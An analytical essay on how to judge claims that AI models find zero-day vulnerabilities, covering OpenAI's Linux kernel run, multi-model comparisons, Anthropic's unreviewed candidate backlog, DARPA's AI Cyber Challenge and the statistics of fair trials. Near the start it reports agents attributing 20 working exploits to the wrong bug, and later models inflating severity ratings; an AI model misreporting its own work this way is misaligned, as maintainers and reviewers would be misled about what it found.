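In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks. According to Help Net Security, human reviewers found that 20 of these attacks had gained full control through a different zero-day from the one assigned to the agent. OpenAI then tightened the rules of the task and added an independent check that each attack uses the assigned bug.

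The 20 attacks worked, so a test that checked only whether the agent had taken control would have passed them all. But the agent attributed them to the wrong bugs. If its report names a harmless bug as the cause, the maintainers may fix that bug and leave the dangerous one in place. Such errors could also inflate the count of distinct bugs, because two attacks attributed to different bugs may both use a third.

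CyberGym handles the same problem by also running each input on a fixed version of the program, but an unknown bug has no fixed version. One substitute would be to apply the agent's patch for its assigned bug and see whether the attack stops working. If the October run had kept the early error rate of 10%, about 117 of its 1,169 attacks would have the wrong cause. The new check should have removed many of them, but it is unclear how many it misses.

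### How many of the 948 were new

The scan and the manual analysis together took ten days. By the end, kernel developers had patched 61 of the 948 bugs in the main version of Linux and were preparing patches for 43 more. People were publicly reporting and discussing another 299, so other researchers were clearly finding many of the same bugs.

OpenAI counts 588 of the bugs as previously unknown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Subtracting the 61 and the 299 from 948 gives exactly 588, so OpenAI probably calculated it that way and included the 43 bugs with patches in preparation. Excluding those leaves 545, about 57% of the total. A headline of "948 zero-days" would therefore be misleading, although even 545 is a very large number.

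The count of 588 may be too low because it leaves out bugs that the agents discovered independently, such as one they found on the first day and another researcher reported on the eighth. The dates of the public reports would help identify these. The count may also be too high, because maintainers keep some reports secret until a patch is ready, and OpenAI couldn't subtract bugs it had no way of knowing about. The maintainers' private records would help identify those.

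It can be hard to tell whether a bug was previously unknown, as a case from May 2026 shows. Hyunwoo Kim had privately reported a Linux bug called Dirty Frag, and the details were supposed to stay secret until 12 May. On 7 May a developer called Trevor, who didn't know about that agreement, published a closely related flaw that he had spotted in a public code change. He told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*) that he hadn't used AI and that "anyone can read code commits". A model that can read recent code changes or search mailing lists could do the same, and it would seem to have discovered a bug that somebody else's work had pointed to. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to cut the model off from such material or log everything it reads.

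Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the overlap. Reports and fixes from October 2026 are too recent to have been in the model's training data, although an old discussion of a bug that nobody fixed could have been. The agents also used at least ten attack techniques that neither OpenAI's researchers nor the outside kernel experts they consulted recognised, so it is hard to explain the run as a replay of published attacks.

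People outside OpenAI have confirmed the 61 patched bugs and given at least some attention to the 299 under discussion. The evidence for the remaining bugs depends more on OpenAI's own tests and reviewers. Maintainers will gradually supply the missing confirmation as they work through the reports. By early November, OpenAI had sent them 304 findings that it rated critical.

### Tools and people

The result reflects the whole system, including the model, the agent software, the virtual machines and the reviewers. Comparing two models in the same system helps isolate the model's contribution. OpenAI had run GPT-5.6 Sol in the same system in July and found 166 privilege escalations for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. The October run found 5.7 times as many at 2.4 times the cost, or about 2.4 times as many per dollar.

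Either ratio suggests that the newer model is much better at finding and exploiting bugs. The comparison is imperfect because developers kept fixing and changing the kernel during the three months in between. Bugs also tend to get harder to find as a search goes on, so spending twice as much in July might not have doubled the total.

APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), by contrast, focuses on the workflow around the model. Its author first tried the workflow on a known OpenBSD bug and had to steer the model by hand. He used what he learned to improve the prompts, the model's record-keeping and the way it built test programs, and the next investigations ran without steering. It is fair to call those later runs "autonomous", but the software already contained an expert's advice. A company that bought the same model without the workflow might get much worse results.

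People also help at the end. At OpenAI, security researchers check every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. This makes the reports more reliable, but the share of correct reports then depends on the reviewers as well as the model, so judging the model requires knowing what the reviewers rejected.

Firefox is clearer evidence in one respect, because an outside organisation, Mozilla, judged the 81 new bugs that GPT-6 Cyber found, and it has released fixes for many of them. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said in a statement reproduced by Help Net Security that several generations of leading models had already helped to harden Firefox before GPT-6 Cyber found these bugs. The earlier searches had therefore missed them, although a repeat search with an older model might also have found some. OpenAI separately lists 30 known Firefox bugs that the model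 showed to be more serious than people had thought, which suggests that somebody checked the 81 against existing records.

### Three models on the same code

In November 2026 the security company Echo published a comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Each model searched the same two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, using the same agent software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the models made 446 findings, which Echo cut to 152 by removing repeats, false alarms and the like. These covered 121 distinct possible issues, of which 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

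Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie concludes that asking which model is best at finding vulnerabilities is "the wrong question". A defender who uses one model may miss a bug that an attacker finds with another. The advice to use more than one model is sensible. But Echo ran each model only once, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the models look for different things.

Suppose the code contained *N* issues and one model found each of them with probability *p* on any run, independently of its other runs. In three runs of that single model, the expected numbers of issues found once, twice and three times would be

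3*Np*(1 − *p*)², 3*Np*²(1 − *p*) and *Np*³.

With *N* = 288 and *p* = 1/6, these come to 100, 20 and 1.3, almost exactly what Echo found with three different models. The low overlap could therefore have come from chance differences between runs. Such differences can be large. In Heelan's 100 runs of o3, the model found the same bug 8 times.

Echo's models probably do differ in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol produced six of the seven findings that passed testing on one library, and GLM-5.3 found six on the other library that the other models missed. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* also found that four models had different strengths on two code bases, and that even a much smaller model could be useful as a second check. To measure how much of Echo's result comes from the choice of model, someone would need to run each model about ten times and compare the overlap in findings between runs of the same model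 with the overlap between different models. If the two were similar, running one cheap model repeatedly might work as well as using three.

A single score would also hide the trade-offs. The last two rows below are calculated from the other three.

| Measure | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that passed testing | 25 | 8 | 9 |
| Search time | 198 minutes | 24 minutes | 174 minutes |
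| Cost | $303 | $30 | $22 |
| Passes per hour | 7.6 | 20 | 3.1 |
| Passes per $100 | 8 | 27 | 41 |

Mythos found the most bugs, GPT-5.6 Sol was the fastest and GLM-5.3 was the cheapest per find, so no single ranking from the one run available would suit every buyer. The costs depend on Echo's terms of access to the models, and spending more time or money on searching might not produce finds at the same rate.

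The number of passes is also less reliable than it looks. Echo tested only the findings a model had rated high or critical in severity, so a model that exaggerates severity gets more of its findings tested. Echo never tested one real, previously known flaw because Mythos had rated it medium. The 42 passes may also include the same bug more than once, since Echo could credit it to each model that found it.

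The models judged severity poorly. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as documented behaviour, not a bug. Echo rated it low after testing. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and that testing confirmed 31 as high.

Echo's testing was automatic. A program can confirm that an attack input has the predicted effect, but the project's developers may have allowed that effect on purpose, or may know that no real application uses the code that way. Echo says that its validation isn't confirmation from maintainers. It also withholds the projects' names until they have been notified, so outsiders can't check the results yet.

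### What maintainers receive

The bugs a model reports are only candidates until someone confirms them, and there can be thousands. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes the state of this work on 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
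| Candidates | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Judged to be real | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed | 97 |

The outside firms judged 90.8% of the 1,900 candidates they reviewed to be real. If Anthropic picked those candidates at random, the other 21,119 probably contain about 19,000 more real vulnerabilities. If it sent the most promising ones first, a sensible use of scarce reviewers, the rate for the rest could be much lower. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred from the remainder would give a good estimate of that rate.

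Some users have seen more false reports. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that about 30% of the flaws three recent models reported in its products were false, although the rate fell as it gave the models more training on its systems. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) also reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said Mythos had found one low-severity bug there, along with several false positives and an issue the project considered insignificant.

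Even a correct bug report takes time to handle, and maintainers may disagree with the finder about how serious the bug is. In *Navigating Mythos haunted world platform security*, Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, discusses a bug in the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. Red Hat would rate the bug as low severity for its own products, because an attacker would need certain conditions and the default settings provide some protection. A count of "serious" bugs can therefore shrink once the people who ship the software assess them.

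Reports that arrive with good evidence and a patch are much easier to deal with. In *Patch the Planet*, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits review the models' findings before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says that the maintainers of aiohttp, a library for web programs, fixed a group of reported issues almost immediately. But the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures that The Indian Express cites. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, though he added the caveat "if true".

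Stenberg's experience with curl became one of the most common arguments that Mythos is overrated. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, calls the result real but not decisive, since Firefox and Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite. Finding one low-severity bug could mean that the model searched badly or that curl had few bugs left to find. Testing on live software can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many bugs the software contains. Evaluators can avoid this problem by planting a known number of bugs.

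## What a convincing test of discovery would contain

The largest test with planted bugs was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built automated systems to find and fix bugs in real open-source programs, and seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final using the organisers' records and the teams' code.

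A good result is convincing only if the best explanation for it is that the model discovered the bugs. Each part of the test's design should therefore rule out another explanation.

| Rival explanation | Control | The AIxCC final |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembered the bug | Newly planted bugs, or code that nobody has published | New bugs in public code |
| Someone told the model where to look | No description or location | 33 bugs anywhere in a project, 30 within a recent change |
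| Only the lucky runs became public | A fixed budget and a report of every attempt | Fixed budgets and one scored round |
| The bugs were easy | Fuzzers and static analysers on the same targets | Fuzzers only, after the event |
| The surrounding tools did the work | A general model in the same tools | None |
| The findings were false | Independent confirmation | Automatic checks, plus experts for patches |
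| Someone revised the claim later | Dated commitments to undisclosed findings | Unnecessary for planted bugs |

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The final's 63 planted bugs were in programs such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers made most of them by hand, altering old n-days so that the resulting bugs could not have appeared in any model's training data. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a bug-repair system, adds that the designers were domain experts who wanted the bugs to resemble real ones.

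Moving an old bug unchanged into a newer version of its program would be more realistic. The Magma benchmark does this, according to *HyperPUT* (2022). But the bug would still match its CVE record, which a model may remember. AIxCC's organisers gave up some realism to reduce that risk. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that the organisers also cut the systems off from the internet, except for approved language models and resources needed to build the systems.

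A model might still notice a planted line because it remembers the original program. Using unpublished code would prevent this. A company could lend a private program for the test, but it would need assurance that the model's provider wouldn't keep the code, and outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment.

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reports finding 28 vulnerabilities, at most 44% of the planted bugs. The Trail of Bits figure is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what one system can do.

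The systems also found real bugs that the organisers hadn't planted, which shows that they could do more than solve artificial exercises. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects. Every team found at least one. Eight of the challenges contained no planted bugs and were there only so that teams could look for real ones.

### Easy targets and hints

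Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, on the same code to see how hard the planted bugs were. They used 16 processor cores for up to six hours on each target and combined three runs. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 bugs, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had deliberately made many of the C bugs easy to trigger to test patching and the merging of duplicate reports.

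The seven systems found 22 of the 29 bugs that the fuzzers missed, which is better evidence of the models' contribution than the headline count of 54. Zhang and colleagues credit this advantage largely to language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. One of these bugs lay behind a compression step. A fuzzer that changes random bytes in a compressed file will usually corrupt it, but a model can write a script that builds the right content and compresses it.

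However, 15 of the 22 were in a recent code change that the organisers had pointed out. These changes were at most about 1,400 lines long, in projects of up to 4.9 million lines. So only seven of the 54 bugs were beyond the fuzzers and found without this hint. Even for those seven, the systems received harnesses, small programs that narrow the search by feeding inputs to chosen parts of a project.

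Longer fuzzing might have found more than 34 bugs, which would shrink the systems' advantage. The researchers also didn't run static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without executing it, as a separate comparison. A convincing trial would give fuzzers and static analysers the same budget as the models and report which bugs only the models found.

### Language models on the Nginx target

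*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tested language models without a team's elaborate system around them, using a target from the AIxCC semifinal, a version of the Nginx web server with 14 planted bugs. OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet triggered 10 each, and o1-mini triggered one.

These scores measure the model's ability to trigger bugs more than its ability to discover them. For each bug, the researchers gave the model the faulty files, the harness and the type of error it had to cause. They had also fixed the other 13 bugs so they wouldn't interfere.

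Each model had up to 15 attempts, and a single success was enough. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a model would trigger 79% of the bugs under this rule. The success rate per attempt would show how reliable the models were.

Some failed attempts came close to triggering a bug. One bug required a web address of more than 2,000 characters beginning with `/old/`. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had apparently spotted the flaw, because it sent an address with the right beginning, but the address was only about 250 characters long and didn't trigger the bug. A trial should record correct hypotheses separately from working inputs, because a fuzzer or a person could often use a correct hypothesis to find a working input.

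Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the bugs were too new to be in the models' training data. That is convincing for models released before the organisers published the target and its solutions, after the August 2024 semifinal. But Zhang and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training cutoff as October 2024, so its training data might include the bugs, and the training data of today's models is even more likely to. Once evaluators publish a set of planted bugs, they need a new set for later models.

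### Do planted bugs resemble natural ones?

Research on fuzzers gives a reason to worry about whether inserted bugs are realistic. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 83 years of processor time. Most targets contained bugs that software had inserted, and some also contained natural bugs with CVE records.

| Program | Inserted bugs found | Natural bugs found |
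|---|---|---|
| tcpdump, which displays network traffic | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |
| SQLite, a database | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |

Across all the targets, the fuzzers found none of the 50 natural bugs. The inserted bugs were likely easier to find, partly because LAVA, the main insertion tool, runs a program on a sample input and places bugs in the code that this run reaches. The bugs therefore end up close to the program's most common path. Many of them also trigger when a few bytes of the input equal a fixed number, which a fuzzer can extract from the program and try.

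The comparison is a little unfair because whatever testing took place before release had already missed the natural bugs. The same is true of any zero-day in released software, so a test of discovery needs bugs that are as hard to find as those.

The results don't apply directly to AIxCC, because experts made its bugs by hand. But some of those bugs were artificial too. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, and others were behind mathematical conditions or encryption. One of the Nginx bugs was in a non-standard option for requesting bytes in reverse order, which a model trained on the standard Nginx code might detect as unusual.

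The way evaluators create bugs can also favour certain bug finders. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) warns that EvilCoder, a tool that uses static analysis to insert bugs, may bias comparisons of static analysers. Similarly, bugs written by a language model might be easier for related models to find.

One way to check whether planted bugs are realistic is to include some natural bugs that became public only after the models' training cutoffs. If the same model leads on both kinds, the planted bugs are probably a reasonable substitute for natural ones. If a model leads only on the planted bugs, its advantage may not carry over to real software.

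### Crediting the model

AIxCC wasn't a direct comparison of models because each team built its own system and chose its own models. Its scores also depended heavily on whether the systems kept running. Compiling Wireshark took about a terabyte of disk space, which may be why the second- and third-placed systems stopped making progress partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. They didn't test the systems with individual parts removed, so they can't say exactly how much the language models contributed.

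To isolate the model's contribution, evaluators should run a general model and a security-trained one in the same agent software with the same tools. To test whether the security training helped, the general model should be the one the security model was trained from. Instructions written for one model can put the other at a disadvantage, so evaluators should spend equal time adjusting the setup for each on practice targets. AIxCC held three unscored rounds on separate challenges, and similar rounds would work well here.

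The evaluators should also fix the budget in advance. AIxCC allowed each finalist $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of model use. Equal spending is the fairest basis of comparison for a buyer, but equal running time may matter more to someone who needs to find bugs before an attacker does. Whichever limit the evaluators choose, they should publish every run. In Heelan's repeated tests of o3, a single selected run could have made the model look either useless or excellent.

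### Confirmation and commitments

When bugs are planted, a computer can confirm most findings by running the model's input on versions of the program with and without each bug. This also shows which bug the input triggers, which matters because an attack can succeed through the wrong bug. Help Net Security reported that some of OpenAI's Linux exploits did this.

Some findings won't match any planted bug. They may be false alarms or real zero-days, so outside experts should review them without knowing which model produced them. The score should then meaningfully penalize false alarms. AIxCC's penalty was mild. A system with half of its submissions wrong on a challenge lost only 6% of its points for that challenge.

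A real zero-day creates another problem, because the finder can't publish the details until the maintainers have fixed it. The finder can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the description immediately and the full description later, and anyone can check that the two match. A hash is a short string of fixed length calculated from a text. Changing even one character of the text produces a different string, and working back from the string to the text isn't practical. The description should include some random characters so that nobody can confirm a guess about the bug by hashing it.

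Anthropic keeps a public ledger of such hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Withdrawn findings stay in the ledger, which makes mistakes harder to hide. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. Posting each hash immediately to an independent archive would solve this.

The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, but its models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those as real, including bugs that others had already reported. A commitment therefore proves what a company claimed, but doesn't show whether the claim was true or new, or how many attempts failed.

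Evaluators, too, should commit to their list of planted bugs by publishing a hash of it before the trial. DARPA first announced that the AIxCC final had 70 planted bugs and later corrected this to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. There is no sign of impropriety, but a published hash would have let outsiders check the correction.

### An invented trial

Suppose a general model finds 24 of 60 planted bugs (40%) and a security-trained model finds 33 (55%). These numbers are invented. If the two results came from independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point gap would be

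1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/60 + 0.55 × 0.45/60) ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from −3 to 33 points, so the trial wouldn't show which model is better.

But both models searched for the same 60 bugs, so evaluators can compare them bug by bug. Bugs that both models found, or that both missed, don't favour either one. If *b* is the number of bugs that only the security-trained model found, *c* the number that only the general model found and *n* the total, the margin is

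1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The same totals of 24 and 33 can produce different margins.

| | Similar finds | Different finds |
|---|---|---|
| Both models found it | 21 | 14 |
| Only the security-trained model found it | 12 | 19 |
| Only the general model found it | 3 | 10 |
| Neither found it | 24 | 17 |
| 95% margin on the gap | 12 points | 17 points |

If the two models find similar sets of bugs, the security-trained model finds 12 of the 15 bugs that only one model finds. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time. If the sets are less similar, it finds 19 of 29 such bugs, and the corresponding probability is about 14%. The totals alone can't distinguish these cases, so evaluators should publish each model's result for every bug.

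Repeating the runs reduces the noise from chance differences between them. Suppose the models' finds are similar and these differences account for half of the variance in the gap. Five runs per model would then reduce the margin of error from 12 points to about 9. More runs could never reduce it below 8.5, because the trial would still use the same 60 bugs.

Adding bugs would narrow the margin more than repeating runs would. With 240 bugs and one run per model, the margin would fall to 6 points, and adding five runs would bring it to about 5. Searching for four times as many bugs should cost less in model fees than repeating the whole test five times, but experts would have to create the extra bugs.

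The bugs should also come from many programs. Suppose the 60 bugs are in five programs, with 12 in each, and the differences between the models' results on bugs in the same program have a correlation of 0.1. The margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 11 × 0.1) ≈ 1.45, from 12 points back to almost 18. With two bugs in each of 30 programs, it would be about 13. AIxCC had this problem to some degree, since five of its 63 bugs were the same mistake repeated in one large function.

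### What would remain unproven

Even a successful larger trial would show only that one model finds more bugs than another in this kind of software. The fuzzers did far better on AIxCC's C bugs than on its Java bugs, so results in one language may not predict results in another well. Evaluators would need separate samples for other languages, each large enough to give a useful margin of error.

Closed-source programs add another step, because the model has to reverse-engineer the compiled program. Evaluators could test this by compiling the same programs with planted bugs and withholding the source. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge used compiled programs, but *ATLANTIS* describes them as simplified, so success on them would be weak evidence that a model could find bugs in a large commercial product.

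Logic flaws are harder to test automatically. If an online shop lets a customer claim the same refund twice, a sanitizer would miss the flaw, as it would the Lunary bug, so the evaluator needs a separate check based on the shop's rules. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) presents a benchmark for flaws of this kind, with patched versions as controls. All of its flaws were already public, however, so a newer model's good score may come partly from memory. Planting new logic flaws in unpublished applications would be a stronger test.

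### Cost and screening

The seven AIxCC finalists spent $359,000 on computing and language models, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That is about $51,000 per team, or $6,600 for each distinct planted bug found, although the money also paid for patching and the search for real bugs. DARPA's figure of $152 per task is much lower because DARPA counted every successful input, patch, alert assessment or bundle of findings separately. These figures exclude the organisers' work and the $2 million that each finalist received to develop its system. o1-preview's run on the 14 Nginx bugs cost only $106, partly because the researchers had already chosen the files.

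A multiple-choice quiz costs almost nothing compared with a full trial, so a buyer with many candidate models might use quiz scores to decide which ones to test fully. If there were ten candidates and each trial cost $50,000, dropping the three lowest scorers would save $150,000. But if quiz scores were unrelated to bug-finding ability, the buyer would have a 30% chance of dropping the best bug finder.

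The true risk is probably lower, since the results in *MiST* are consistent with a modest link between quiz scores and skill at judging code. It still makes sense to drop only models with very low scores, and only after checking that the grading script could parse their answers. Having models reproduce a few dozen recent bugs would take more resources than a quiz but would be a better screen, because triggering a described bug is part of the work that the full trial tests.
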